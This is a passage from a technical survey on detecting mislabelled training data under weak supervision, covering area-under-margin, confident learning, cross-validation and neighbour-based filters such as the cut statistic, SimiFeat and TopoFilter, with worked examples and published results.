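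AUM(x, y) = (1/T) Σ_t [z_y(x) − max_{i≠y} z_i(x)]

The logits z come from the network at epoch t. A positive margin means the network predicts the assigned label. The table follows three invented weak labels on yes-or-no questions.

| Weak label | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 | Epoch 5 | AUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, easy | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 2.6 |
| Correct, hard | −1.0 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | −0.3 |
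| Wrong | −0.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 | −1.0 | 2.0 | −0.9 |

At epoch 2, for example, the student gives the wrong label a logit of 0.0 and the other answer 2.5, so the margin is −2.5. Averaging over the five epochs gives:

- Easy correct label: (0.5 + 1.5 + 3.0 + 3.5 + 4.5) / 5 = 2.6
- Wrong label: (−0.5 − 2.5 − 2.5 − 1.0 + 2.0) / 5 = −0.9

With two possible answers, the loss is ln(1 + e^(−margin)). At epoch 5 it is 0.13 for the wrong label and 0.31 for the hard correct one, so a developer who looked only at the final loss would trust the wrong label more. The loss at the first epoch is misleading in the same way. AUM ranks the wrong label last because it also includes the epochs in between.

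Forgetting counts use less of the training history. *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning* (Toneva, Sordoni et al., 2018) counts a forgetting event each time a network fails to predict a label that it predicted the last time it saw the example. It ranks examples that the network never learned as the most forgotten. With 20% of CIFAR-10's labels randomly changed, the most forgotten examples were mislabelled, and the network forgot every mislabelled example at least once.

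A single forgetting event is weak evidence that a label is wrong, however. With the original labels, only 31% of CIFAR-10's training images were never forgotten in any of their five runs, and the images that the networks forgot most often had unusual features. The count is also informative only after long training. In the table above, the student learns the wrong label only at epoch 5 and has no time to forget it, so the wrong label's count is zero, the same as the easy correct label's.

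*Dataset Cartography* (Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues, 2020) maps each example by its confidence and variability. Confidence is the average probability the model gives the assigned label over the epochs, and variability is the standard deviation of that probability. In the table, confidence is 0.87 for the easy correct label, 0.44 for the hard one and 0.34 for the wrong one. Labels with low confidence and low variability are the most suspect. The model keeps changing its prediction on examples with high variability.

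To test this, they flipped 1% of the labels in WinoGrande, a set of fill-in-the-blank reasoning questions, and fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa-large on the result. A simple classifier that used only confidence separated flipped from unflipped labels perfectly in a balanced test. One that used only variability had an F1 score of 70%. The test was easier than most real cases, because they flipped only labels that had been easy for the model to learn.

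They then applied the confidence classifier to the original labels and re-annotated samples without seeing those labels. On SNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, 76% of the flagged examples were mislabelled or ambiguous, compared with 4% of the rest. On WinoGrande, the figures were 67% and 13%.

### Setting a cutoff with deliberate errors

AUM ranks labels but does not supply a cutoff between wrong and correct ones. Zero is a poor choice because it would flag the hard correct label in the table. In Pleiss and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-100 with 40% wrong labels, up to 40% of the correct labels had a negative AUM.

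Their solution is to add errors on purpose and see what AUM these get. For N examples in c classes:

1. The developer picks N/(c + 1) examples at random and assigns them to a new class that does not really exist.
2. The network trains on all the data until the first scheduled drop in its learning rate, while the developer records the margins. Stopping there limits memorization.
3. The 99th percentile of AUM among the deliberately mislabelled examples becomes the cutoff.
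4. The developer flags every other example whose AUM is at or below the cutoff.
5. A second run with different deliberate errors scores the examples that the first run used up.

If the cutoff in the invented example were −0.5, the procedure would flag the wrong label and keep the hard correct one. The network can learn the new class only by memorizing its examples, so they behave much like random mistakes. The procedure is more disruptive when there are few classes. In each run, it mislabels one example in eleven when there are ten classes, but a third of the pool on a yes-or-no task.

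On CIFAR-10 with 40% random errors, removing the flagged examples cut test error from 43.3% to 12.5%. Removing exactly the mislabeled examples would have given 9.7%. The method did far worse when 40% of each class carried the label of one particular other class. Test error was then 41.3%, compared with 43.7% for ordinary training. If 40% of birds are labeled "dog", the network learns to give birds a fairly high logit for "dog". Those wrong labels then have higher margins than the deliberate errors, so the cutoff misses many of them. A loss-based score will miss a supervisor's systematic mistakes in the same way if the strong student learns them.

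### Hard examples that look like errors

A rare breed of dog and a bird labelled "dog" can both have a high loss, because few other examples support either label. Discarding examples like the rare dog hurts accuracy. Swayamdipta and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on different thirds of WinoGrande, whose labels are mostly correct. Accuracy was 69.4% with the third that had the highest confidence, 73.3% with a random third and 77.9% with the third that was hardest to learn.

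A label with a high loss is more likely to be wrong when more of the labels are wrong overall. Suppose a score flags 80% of wrong labels and 10% of correct ones. If 5% of all labels are wrong, only 30% of the flagged labels are errors, but if 30% of all labels are wrong, 77% of the flagged ones are. Weak supervisors often have error rates that high, so their flagged labels are more likely to be wrong than those in a carefully checked dataset. But their errors also tend to fall on hard questions, which makes wrong labels harder to separate from correct ones.

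Averaging margins and setting the cutoff with deliberately mislabeled examples both seem to help. On the original CIFAR-100, Pleiss and colleagues compared AUM, which does both, with INCV, which filters data by repeated cross-validation and then trains two networks that select small-loss examples for each other. INCV removed 27.4% of the images and raised test error from 33.0% to 38.2%, while AUM removed 13.0% and lowered test error to 31.8%. INCV had probably discarded many hard but correctly labeled examples.

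### Fine-tuning a pretrained language model

Most of these methods were developed on image classifiers trained from scratch for dozens or hundreds of epochs, but developers usually fine-tune a language model for only one to three. In three epochs, an example can have at most one forgetting event, and its average margin is taken over only three values. A large model may also fit wrong labels before the developer has taken many measurements.

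A developer can get more measurements by scoring the pool several times within an epoch, but this requires running the student over the pool each time. Leaving the scored labels out of training also prevents the student from memorizing them. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) applies dataset cartography to held-out examples by computing their probabilities after every epoch.

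When training lasts only one epoch, each label's loss is measured before the student has trained on that label, so the loss cannot reflect memorization. But some labels come up before the student has learned the task and others near the end of training, so their losses are not directly comparable. To correct for this, the developer can compare each label's loss only with losses from the same stretch of training, or average it over runs that present the data in different random orders.

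Unlike the early image classifiers, a pretrained model often knows something about the task, so its loss can be informative before any fine-tuning. In one method that Wen and colleagues' AI agents developed, the student compares two possible answers before it is fine-tuned, under several prompt templates and with the answers in both orders. The average margin shows which answer the model favours, and the spread shows how much this depends on the prompt. When Wen and colleagues tried this with Sonnet 4.0 on production data for chat helpfulness, the margins were too weak to correct many labels. They had asked the model to choose between A and B with a single token, and they suspect that letting it reason first might work better.

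*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) describes a related method called LAFT, which compares each label with ChatGPT's prediction and divides the data into clean, ambiguous and noisy sets. Goel and colleagues found that weak supervisors correctly answer some questions that their students cannot, so filtering labels this way in weak-to-strong training can discard the supervisor's most useful ones.

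### Human errors are harder to find

In *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, Chong, Hong and Manning (2022) tested the loss of fine-tuned language models directly as a score for finding label errors. They fine-tuned a model on one part of a dataset, errors included, and ranked the labels in another part from highest loss to lowest. In a second version, they averaged the probabilities of three fine-tuned models before computing the loss.

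Chong and colleagues also made the test errors more realistic. Some datasets have labels of two qualities, such as individual crowd workers' answers and a later expert decision. They replaced some of the better labels with the worse ones where the two disagreed, so that every error was one a person had made. The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve, which would roughly equal the share of wrong labels if the ranking were random. In TweetNLP, the task is to label the part of speech of each word in a tweet.

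| Dataset and source of errors | Share wrong | One model | Three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| TweetNLP, individual annotators | 5% | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| SNLI, individual annotators | 5% | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| TweetNLP, majority of crowd workers | 20% | 0.48 | 0.48 |

The ranking is more than ten times better than chance in the top two rows and a little over twice as good as chance in the last row, where most of the annotators made the same mistake. Averaging three models helped on SNLI but not with these shared mistakes.

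The method also found errors in published datasets. For 69% of the most suspicious labels on IMDB, a set of film reviews, fewer than three of five crowd workers agreed with the original label.

Labels with random or class-dependent errors had losses that were clearly separate from those of correct labels. The losses for human errors overlapped heavily with those of correct labels, because people's mistakes depend on the text and a model can learn to repeat them. As Chong and colleagues added more human errors to TweetNLP, accuracy on the correct labels fell steadily. Accuracy measured against the faulty labels appeared to rise for the harder kinds of human error.

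Burns and colleagues' weak labels also have errors that depend on the example, so results with random errors probably make loss look more useful than it is for weak supervision. Better models found more errors, which is encouraging for strong students. Across a wide range of models and training settings, models with lower overall loss on the task detected errors with higher precision, with an r² of 0.94 on TweetNLP.

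More recent work suggests that fixed cutoffs remain a problem. *Hide and Seek in Noise Labels* (2025) reports that losses on correct and wrong labels overlapped throughout the fine-tuning of small language models, while the average loss kept falling. A cutoff that suited one stage of training would therefore be wrong at another. *MANTRA* (2025) tracks losses while fine-tuning pretrained models on data with injected errors, and drops suspicious examples gradually to keep the early training data varied. *Toward Reliable Infant Pose Estimation* (2026), which studies how to locate joints in images of infants, avoids a fixed cutoff by clustering features of each label's loss curve.

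Training settings also affect the scores. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) notes that the quality of loss histories depends heavily on how well the model performs, and that a developer with no known label errors has little to tune the settings against. The study mostly used default settings and briefly tried tuning on a small set with both noisy and corrected labels. A developer without such a set can partly make up for it by adding errors deliberately, but tuning on random errors would favour settings that detect random errors.

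### The drop in loss

Wen and colleagues' agents also developed a score that they called epiplexity:

epiplexity = loss at first encounter − loss at last encounter

The name comes from *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026), which defines epiplexity as the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. The agents' version is much simpler. They took a large drop in loss as a sign that the student had learned a real pattern, and a drop near zero as a sign of noise. They then moved the 40% of labels with the lowest scores towards a probability of 0.5, moving the lowest-scoring ones furthest.

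This reading differs from small-loss selection, which keeps any label with a low loss, whether or not the loss fell during training. If the pretrained student already gives a correct label a probability of 0.98, the loss starts at 0.02 and can hardly fall. Small-loss selection keeps this label, while epiplexity ranks it alongside noisy labels. Epiplexity ranks labels higher if the student first gives them a low probability but can learn them, and these may include some of the hard correct labels that small-loss selection drops.

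The score depends heavily on when training stops. The table applies it to the three labels from the margin example.

| Weak label | First loss | Drop by epoch 3 | Drop by epoch 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, easy | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Correct, hard | 1.31 | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| Wrong | 0.97 | −1.60 | 0.85 |

After three epochs, the score ranks the wrong label last. By the fifth epoch, the student has memorized the wrong label, which now scores higher than the easy correct one. We can't tell from the difference between two losses whether the student learned a general pattern or memorized a single answer.

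Before applying the score, the agents replaced each weak label with a soft label from a copy of the student that had trained on the other half of the data. An uncertain soft label limits how far the loss can fall. If the soft label gives "yes" a probability of 0.6, the loss cannot go below 0.67. A student that starts by predicting 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, so its loss can drop by at most 0.02, even if it learns the label perfectly. A soft label of 0.95 allows a drop of 0.49. Low epiplexity may therefore just mean that the soft label was uncertain. Wen and colleagues judged the method by the final student's accuracy, so their result does not show how well the drop in loss separates correct labels from wrong ones.

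## Confident learning: finding errors from out-of-sample predictions

Once a student has memorized a wrong label, the loss on that label no longer reveals the mistake. A developer can avoid this by scoring each label with a copy of the student that trained only on other labels. *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) uses these out-of-sample predictions to list suspect labels and estimate how many labels are wrong. The method works well when the chance of an error depends only on the true class. It misses most mistakes that recur throughout the data, because every copy of the student learns them.

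### Predicting labels the model has not seen

K-fold cross-validation gives every label a prediction from a model that did not train on it:

1. The developer splits the weakly labelled pool into K parts, called folds.
2. For each fold, a fresh copy of the model trains on the labels in the other K − 1 folds.
3. That copy predicts probabilities for the fold it has not seen.

With four folds, each copy trains on three quarters of the labels. The results are out-of-sample probabilities, also called cross-fitted predictions.

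Without out-of-sample predictions, a student may agree with every label. One student in *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) fitted all 75 of its weak labels perfectly, although it was only about as accurate as its supervisor on new examples.

Near-duplicates can defeat the purpose of the folds. If two almost identical questions carry the same wrong label and land in different folds, a model trained on one will repeat that label on the other. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, audited a set of 400,000 scanned pages from tobacco litigation and found that 35.2% of its test pages had a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training data. A developer should therefore keep paraphrases, and questions about the same passage, in the same fold.

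### The algorithm on eight labels

The eight weak labels below are invented answers to yes-or-no questions. The probabilities come from cross-validation.

| Example | Weak label | P(yes) | P(no) | Confident class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.95 | 0.05 | yes |
| 2 | yes | 0.90 | 0.10 | yes |
| 3 | yes | 0.75 | 0.25 | yes |
| 4 | yes | 0.20 | 0.80 | no |
| 5 | no | 0.05 | 0.95 | no |
| 6 | no | 0.15 | 0.85 | no |
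| 7 | no | 0.55 | 0.45 | neither |
| 8 | no | 0.85 | 0.15 | yes |

Confident learning first computes a threshold for each class, the average probability of that class among the examples labelled with it:

t_yes = (0.95 + 0.90 + 0.75 + 0.20) / 4 = 0.70

t_no = (0.95 + 0.85 + 0.45 + 0.15) / 4 = 0.60

An example belongs confidently to a class if its probability for that class reaches the threshold. If it reaches the thresholds of several classes, the method assigns it to the most probable one. Example 7 reaches neither threshold, so the method leaves it out of the count. Separate thresholds correct for a model that is more confident about some classes than others. For example, if the model gives high "yes" probabilities to every example, t_yes rises too.

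The method then counts the examples for each pair of weak label and confident class in a table that Northcutt and colleagues call the confident joint. The table leaves out examples like number 7, so the method rescales each row to add up to the number of examples with that weak label. Three of the four "no" labels were counted, so it multiplies the "no" row by 4/3.

| | Confident yes | Confident no | Rescaled yes | Rescaled no |
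|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled yes | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Labelled no | 1 | 2 | 1.33 | 2.67 |

Dividing the rescaled counts by 8 gives the estimated share of examples with each combination of weak label and true label. The off-diagonal counts total 1 + 1.33 = 2.33, so an estimated 2.33/8, or 29%, of the labels are wrong. The table also gives an error rate for each true class. An estimated 4.33 examples are truly "yes", and the supervisor labelled 1.33 of them "no", a rate of 31%. For true "no" examples, the rate is 1/3.67, or 27%. Real estimates need far more than eight labels.

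The simplest way for the developer to flag suspects is to take the off-diagonal examples, numbers 4 and 8. Another is to use the rescaled counts as a quota for each weak label and remove that many of its least probable examples. Here the quotas are 1 and 1.33, which rounds to 1, so this also removes numbers 4 and 8. Flagging every example whose label differs from its most probable class would add number 7.

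Northcutt and colleagues recommend ranking the labels by normalized margin, which is the probability of the weak label minus the highest probability of any other class. The margin is −0.70 for example 8, −0.60 for example 4 and −0.10 for example 7. Their open-source package, cleanlab, converts the margin into a quality score between 0 and 1 (*Adaptive Ensemble Selection for Noisy Labels on Tabular Data*, 2026). This score is not a calibrated probability that the label is correct, because the model was trained on weak labels and its probabilities estimate how likely the supervisor is to give each label.

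### What the guarantee requires

Northcutt and colleagues prove that the confident joint finds exactly the wrong labels under these conditions:

- The chance of each kind of error depends only on the true class.
- The supervisor gives each label more often to examples of its own class than to examples of any other class. With two classes, this means that the two error rates add up to less than 1.
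- Each predicted probability may be inaccurate, but it falls on the same side of the threshold as the ideal probability would.
- No example reaches the thresholds of two classes at once.

Under these conditions, the method can find errors even in a class where most labels are wrong. Suppose half the true answers are "yes" and half are "no". A supervisor labels 60% of the true "yes" answers "no", and 10% of the true "no" answers "yes". An ideal model of this supervisor gives the following probabilities.

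| | P(yes) | P(no) |
|---|---|---|
| True answer yes | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| True answer no | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Threshold | 0.34 | 0.78 |

The most probable label is always "no", so removing every label that disagrees with it would discard all the "yes" labels and keep every wrong "no". With the thresholds, examples whose true answer is "yes" count as "yes", because their "yes" probability of 0.40 is above the "yes" threshold of 0.34, while their "no" probability of 0.60 is below the "no" threshold of 0.78. The other examples count as "no", so the method identifies every error.

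The normalized margin does worse here, ranking a wrong "no" (+0.20) as more reliable than a correct "yes" (−0.20). A developer can fix this by subtracting each class's threshold from its probability before computing the margin, which changes the values to −0.24 for the "no" and +0.24 for the "yes".

The guarantee fails when errors depend on the example. Suppose a supervisor labels every positive review that contains a negation as negative and makes no other mistakes. If a fifth of the positive reviews contain a negation, the error rates are 20% for positive reviews and 0% for negative ones, which satisfies the second condition. But a model that learns this rule gives every weak label, including the wrong ones, a probability close to 1. All the confident counts then lie on the diagonal, and the estimated error rate is about zero.

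The method can also flag correct labels when examples are unusual. In a later audit of test sets, *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021), it flagged a photograph taken from inside a cockpit that was correctly labeled "airplane". Sarcasm caused similar trouble when the 2019 study used a simple word-based classifier to check the star ratings of Amazon reviews.

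### Tests with artificial errors

In the 2019 study, Northcutt and colleagues changed some labels in the CIFAR-10 image set, at rates that depended on the true class. They computed probabilities by four-fold cross-validation, removed the flagged examples and trained a new network on the rest. The table shows its test accuracy.

| Wrong labels | No removal | Co-teaching | Confident learning |
|---|---|---|---|
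| 20% | 78.4 | 81.2 | 91.1 |
| 40% | 60.2 | 62.9 | 86.7 |
| 70% | 27.0 | 30.5 | 32.4 |

On CIFAR-10 with 20% of labels wrong, confident learning found 86% of the errors, and 67% of the labels it flagged were wrong. With 40% wrong, those figures were 91% and 78%. Removing the correctly labelled images it had flagged did little harm, because CIFAR-10 has plenty of similar images. With 70% wrong, the method barely helped, probably because networks trained on such poor labels gave poor predictions. These tests favour confident learning, since the artificial errors satisfy its main assumption.

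### The audit of ten test sets

Naturally occurring errors are a harder test. In the 2021 audit, Northcutt and colleagues applied confident learning to ten widely used datasets. Where possible, they took a model trained on a dataset's training set and fine-tuned it on the test set with cross-validation. They then showed each flagged example to five crowd workers, who could choose the original label, the model's predicted label, both or neither. They counted an example as an error if fewer than three workers chose the original label.

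| Dataset | Flagged | Checked | Confirmed as errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100 | 100 | 15% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 275 | 275 | 20% |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 2,235 | 2,235 | 26% |
| Caltech-256 (photographs) | 2,360 | 2,360 | 19% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 5,440 | 5,440 | 54% |
| QuickDraw (sketches) | 6,825,383 | 2,500 | 75% |
| 20news (forum posts) | 93 | 93 | 88% |
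| IMDB (film reviews) | 1,310 | 1,310 | 55% |
| Amazon Reviews | 533,249 | 1,000 | 73% |
| AudioSet (sound clips) | 307 | 307 | 90% |

On average, the workers confirmed 51% of the flagged labels, which implies that at least 3.3% of all labels were wrong. Discarding every flagged label would therefore remove about as many correct labels as wrong ones.

The crowd workers saw only flagged examples, so their answers can't be used to estimate how many errors the method missed. Experts therefore reviewed about one flagged and one unflagged image from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They found a problem with 41.4% of the flagged labels and 16.0% of the unflagged ones. Since 89% of the images were unflagged, confident learning had flagged about a quarter of the problems. Many of the problems it missed were images that fitted two classes. Of the labels that the experts replaced with the model's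 suggestion, it had flagged about 40%.

The audit also suggests that more capable models can be worse at detecting errors. The researchers tested 34 ImageNet models on 1,428 images with corrected labels. NASNet-large ranked first on the original, wrong labels but 29th on the corrected ones, while the much smaller ResNet-18 went from last to first. Some of this reversal is probably a selection effect, because the researchers had found these images with ResNet-50, which is similar to ResNet-18. Images on which both NASNet and ResNet-50 repeated the wrong label were unlikely to be included.

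### Mistakes that recur across the data

The audit by Larson and Leach avoids this selection effect because people reviewed all 400,000 pages. Each page has one of 16 labels, such as letter, memo or invoice. The dataset's creators never published definitions of these labels, so the same confusions recur. Of the 3,878 pages labelled "letter" that the reviewers moved to another class, 84% were memos.

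Larson and Leach applied confident learning to the 40,000 test pages, using 11 models trained on the separate training pages. According to the human review, 11.8% of the test labels were wrong or doubtful. Confident learning estimated this share at 2.0% to 6.0%, depending on the model. It flagged only 10.5% to 22.8% of the wrong labels, and about half of the labels it flagged were correct. The most accurate model, LayoutLMv3, found the fewest errors.

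Ranking the pages by cleanlab's quality score still helped find errors. When Larson and Leach took as many of the lowest-scoring pages as there were wrong labels, 34.5% to 40.0% of those pages were mislabeled, around three times the rate expected by chance. The default cutoff was too strict because the models had learned many of the mistakes and the method underestimated how many there were. Flagging every page where the model's prediction differed from the label found more of the errors than the default cutoff did (23.5% to 38.4%), with only slightly lower precision.

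For example, the test set contains 54 copies of a placeholder reading "IMAGE NOT AVAILABLE ONLINE", which fits none of the 16 classes. Of these, 43 are labeled "advertisement", and all 45 classifiers trained on the original labels predicted "advertisement" for every copy. Comparing predictions with labels therefore flags only the 11 copies with other labels, although all 54 labels are wrong.

### Whether cross-validation is worth the cost

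Four-fold cross-validation requires four additional training runs, and it doesn't always give better scores. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* compares cross-fitted scores with scores from a model that trained on the labels it scores. The table shows the percentage of wrong labels that each method missed when it flagged as many labels as there were errors. The first two columns of results use the margin at the end of training. The last column uses the margin computed from a single model's predictions, averaged over all training epochs.

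| Dataset and errors | One model | Cross-fitted | Confident learning, cross-fitted | One model, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% random | 9.4 | 10.9 | 9.3 | 7.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 20%, one other class | 11.7 | 29.1 | 33.1 | 6.1 |
| CIFAR-10N, 9% human errors | 33.4 | 29.9 | 37.4 | 23.4 |
| Clothing1M, 38% real errors | 30.5 | 30.5 | 38.4 | 28.4 |
| Human Activity, 20% random | 31.8 | 25.7 | 25.6 | 8.3 |

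Cross-fitting helped on Human Activity, a set of sensor readings, where the model had memorized many wrong labels. On the other datasets, the researchers had mostly stopped training before memorization became severe, so there was less to gain. They suggest the losses may have occurred because each copy of the model trains on fewer examples, and because one copy may be more confident than another, which distorts a ranking that combines their scores. Ranking labels within each fold would avoid this distortion, but the share of wrong labels can vary between folds.

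*Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) also reports that confident learning needed about 23 minutes of computing time for its four additional models, while an audit of 5,000 labels that used only the final model took 14 seconds. When some classes were more likely to be confused than others, the audit separated wrong labels from right ones better than confident learning did in every run.

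These comparisons used image classifiers and models for tabular data. Cross-fitting may be more useful for a large language model that memorizes its labels within a few epochs, but it is unnecessary when fine-tuning lasts only one epoch.

### Choosing a model for weak labels

Confident learning can't find label errors using the weak supervisor's own probabilities. On a yes-or-no question, the supervisor's label is whichever answer has a probability above 0.5, so both class thresholds are also above 0.5. The other answer has a probability below 0.5 and can never reach its threshold, so the estimated error rate is zero however bad the labels are.

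The strong student is a better choice because it can use knowledge from its pretraining to contradict the supervisor. However, picking the student that best predicts held-out weak labels can backfire, since a student can improve on that measure by learning the supervisor's mistakes. If the supervisor's accuracy is a and the student agrees with a share A of held-out weak labels, then:

share of wrong labels that the student repeats ≥ (A − a) / (1 − a)

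Suppose a developer has good reason to think that 75% of the weak labels are correct, and the cross-fitted student agrees with 95% of all the weak labels. Correct labels can account for at most 75 points of that agreement, so at least 20 points must come from wrong labels. Since 25% of the labels are wrong, the student would treat at least 80% of the wrong labels as correct. Low agreement does not prove that the student repeats few errors, because it may disagree with correct labels as well.

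Chong and colleagues found that better language models detect more label errors, which seems to conflict with the results for LayoutLMv3. The difference probably comes from the kind of error. A better model is more likely to contradict an annotator's isolated slip, but it is also better at learning a mistake that follows a rule.

Cross-validation helps only with the first kind. Suppose a supervisor mislabels a single sentence by accident. The copy that scores it was not trained on that label, so its prediction depends on the correct labels of similar sentences and on pretraining. But suppose the supervisor mislabels all 100 sentences that contain a double negative. With four folds, each copy trains on about 75 of these wrong labels and repeats the mistake on the other 25. Using ten folds makes this worse, because each copy trains on about 90. A larger pool would not solve the problem either.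 *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves, for a class of regression problems, that a model trained on biased weak labels does not converge to the true answers as the data grows.

If the developer suspects that a mistake is limited to one topic or type of question, they can put all examples of that kind in the same fold. The copy that scores them then cannot learn the mistake from their labels, but it may also predict less accurately because it has not trained on any examples of that kind.

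Another option is to use a pretrained model that has never trained on the weak labels. In the 2019 study, Northcutt and colleagues used a network pretrained on ImageNet to check WebVision, a set of over a million images labelled with the search terms used to find them. This took three minutes on a laptop. In weak-to-strong training, the developer could use the strong model's predictions from before fine-tuning, as Wen and colleagues' agents did. These predictions cannot contain mistakes learned from the weak labels, although the model may make some of the same mistakes because of its pretraining.

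Confident learning needs a fixed set of classes that mean the same thing in every example, such as yes-or-no answers or sentiment labels. It is poorly suited to the letters of a multiple-choice test, because option A means something different in each question and a threshold for "A" captures little more than a preference for the first position. A developer can instead turn each option into a separate example labeled "correct" or "incorrect", keeping all the options for one question in the same fold.

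## Comparing a label with similar examples

Cross-validation checks a weak label against a model trained on other weak labels. A developer can skip that training and compare the label directly with the labels on similar examples, using the strong model's representations to decide which examples are similar. This works well for isolated mistakes. But when the supervisor mislabels most of a group of similar examples, the few correct labels look wrong.

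### Agreement among neighbours

The developer runs every example through the strong model and saves a representation, which is a vector of activations from one layer. For a text, this can be the vector at the last token or the average over all tokens. The input should leave out the weak label, because otherwise two examples might be close only because their labels match. For each example i, the developer then finds the k other examples with the nearest vectors and computes the share that have the same weak label:

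agreement_i = (1/k) × Σ over neighbours j of [label_j = label_i]

The bracket is 1 if the labels match and 0 if they don't.

Suppose a group of similar yes-or-no questions all have the true answer "yes", but the supervisor has labelled a random 20% of them "no". On average, eight of a question's ten nearest neighbours are labelled "yes" and two "no", so a wrong "no" gets an agreement of about 0.2 and a correct "yes" about 0.8. If the errors are independent, most of the ten neighbours have the right label 97% of the time, and a wrong label can then be detected by majority vote.

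Now suppose the supervisor misunderstands these questions and labels 80% of them "no". A typical question has eight neighbours labelled "no" and two labelled "yes", so the wrong labels get an agreement of 0.8 and the correct ones get 0.2. A developer who removes labels with low agreement will remove nearly all the correct labels and keep nearly all the wrong ones. As with repeated samples, adding more votes only makes the wrong majority more consistent. The developer sees the same eight-to-two split whether the majority is right or wrong.

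Agreement is also not a calibrated probability that a label is right. Suppose the developer in the first case knew that a question and its ten neighbours all had the same answer, and that errors were independent with a rate of 20%. A "no" label with eight "yes" neighbours would then have about one chance in a thousand of being right, although its agreement is 0.2. In the second case, the same calculation would give a typical wrong label a probability above 0.999 of being right.

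### The cut statistic

Agreement favours common labels. If 90% of a pool is labelled "yes", a "yes" label will match most of its neighbours even if they have nothing to do with it. Lang, Vijayaraghavan and Sontag (2022), in *Training Subset Selection for Weak Supervision*, corrected for this with an older score called the cut statistic. They link two examples if either is among the other's K nearest neighbours, and closer pairs get a higher weight:

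w_ij = 1 / (1 + distance between i and j)

A link is cut if its two labels differ. J_i is the total weight of example i's cut links. Let p be the share of the pool that has the same label as example i. If labels were assigned at random in the pool's proportions, J_i would have this mean and variance:

μ_i = (1 − p) Σ_j w_ij

σ_i² = p(1 − p) Σ_j w_ij²

The cut statistic is the number of standard deviations between J_i and that mean:

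Z_i = (J_i − μ_i) / σ_i

A low value means fewer conflicts than chance would produce, so the label is more likely to be right. The table gives Z for labels with ten equally distant neighbours.

| Label | Share of pool with this label | Matching neighbours | Expected by chance | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 50% | 8 | 5 | −1.90 |
| no | 50% | 2 | 5 | +1.90 |
| yes | 90% | 8 | 9 | +1.05 |
| no | 10% | 2 | 1 | −1.05 |

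In the unbalanced pool, a "no" with two matching neighbours ranks above a "yes" with eight. This stops the score from discarding a rare class altogether, but it can also make a few wrong "no" labels close together look reliable.

Lang and colleagues tested the cut statistic on labels from simple rules like Snorkel's labelling functions. They combined the rules using five methods, including majority vote and Snorkel itself. With all five methods, selecting Yelp reviews by the cut statistic gave more accurate labels than selecting them by the entropy of the combined label. They also fine-tuned the language models BERT and RoBERTa on the selected labels from seven text datasets. Average accuracy rose in 61 of the 70 combinations of dataset, method and model, and the mean gain was 3.65 points.

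They used true labels to choose what share of the pool to keep, although 100 were usually enough. Keeping 60% in every case gave a median gain of 1.7 points, but they chose 60% after seeing which fixed share worked best.

### SimiFeat and TopoFilter

Zhu, Dong and Liu (2021), in *Detecting Corrupted Labels Without Training a Model to Predict*, introduced SimiFeat, which comes in two versions. The simpler one flags a label if a different class is the most common one in its neighbourhood. The other ranks labels, using the share v_c of each class c in the neighbourhood:

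score = v_label / √(Σ_c v_c²)

Suppose three classes have shares of 0.6, 0.4 and 0 in a neighbourhood. A label of the first class scores 0.83 and a label of the second scores 0.55. In another neighbourhood, with shares of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, a label of the first class scores 0.59. Plain agreement would rank this last label below the one with a share of 0.4, even though only the last label matches the most common class in its neighbourhood. With only two classes, the score and plain agreement rank labels in the same order.

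To set a cutoff, SimiFeat estimates how many labels in each class are wrong and flags that many of the lowest-scoring ones. The estimate comes from the pattern of labels among neighbours. This resembles the Dawid-Skene approach, with neighbours in place of supervisors, and also requires their errors to be independent.

On CIFAR-10 photographs labeled by crowd workers, the ranking version of SimiFeat found wrong labels with an F1 score of 0.83, compared with 0.56 for confident learning. Much of this advantage came from the representation, which Zhu and colleagues took from a network trained without labels. When every method used features from CLIP, a model pretrained on images and text, confident learning reached 0.70 and SimiFeat 0.87.

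TopoFilter also considers how the neighbours connect to one another. Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *A Topological Filter for Learning with Label Noise*, describe these steps:

1. Link each example to its nearest neighbours, then delete every link between examples with different labels.
2. For each label, keep only the largest group of examples that the remaining links connect.
3. Among the kept examples, drop any whose label matches less than a share ζ of its nearest neighbours.

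The network then trains on the remaining examples, and the procedure repeats with the new representations. Wu and colleagues suggest starting with a high ζ, such as 3/4, and lowering it towards 1/2 as the network improves.

The second step can remove a small, isolated cluster of wrong labels, which a plain agreement check would miss because the labels match one another. It can also remove correct labels. If the "yes" questions about chemistry lie far from those about history, the step keeps only the larger group.

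On CIFAR-10 with 60% of labels randomly changed, TopoFilter raised test accuracy from 73.7% to 80.5%. Without the third step, it reached 78.7%. Wu and colleagues also prove that, with enough data, the labels it keeps are correct more often than the original ones. But the proof assumes that the chance of an error depends only on the true class and is below one half, so it doesn't cover a cluster with 80% wrong labels.

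### Choosing the representation, distance and k

All these methods need nearby examples to have the same true label. Zhu and colleagues measured how often an image and all its nearest neighbours belonged to the same class, and compared this with how well SimiFeat found the crowd workers' errors on CIFAR-10.

| Source of the features | All neighbours in the same class | F1 for finding errors |
|---|---|---|
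| Trained without labels on a different image set | 19% | 0.60 |
| Trained on ImageNet labels | 48% | 0.80 |
| CLIP | 64% | 0.87 |
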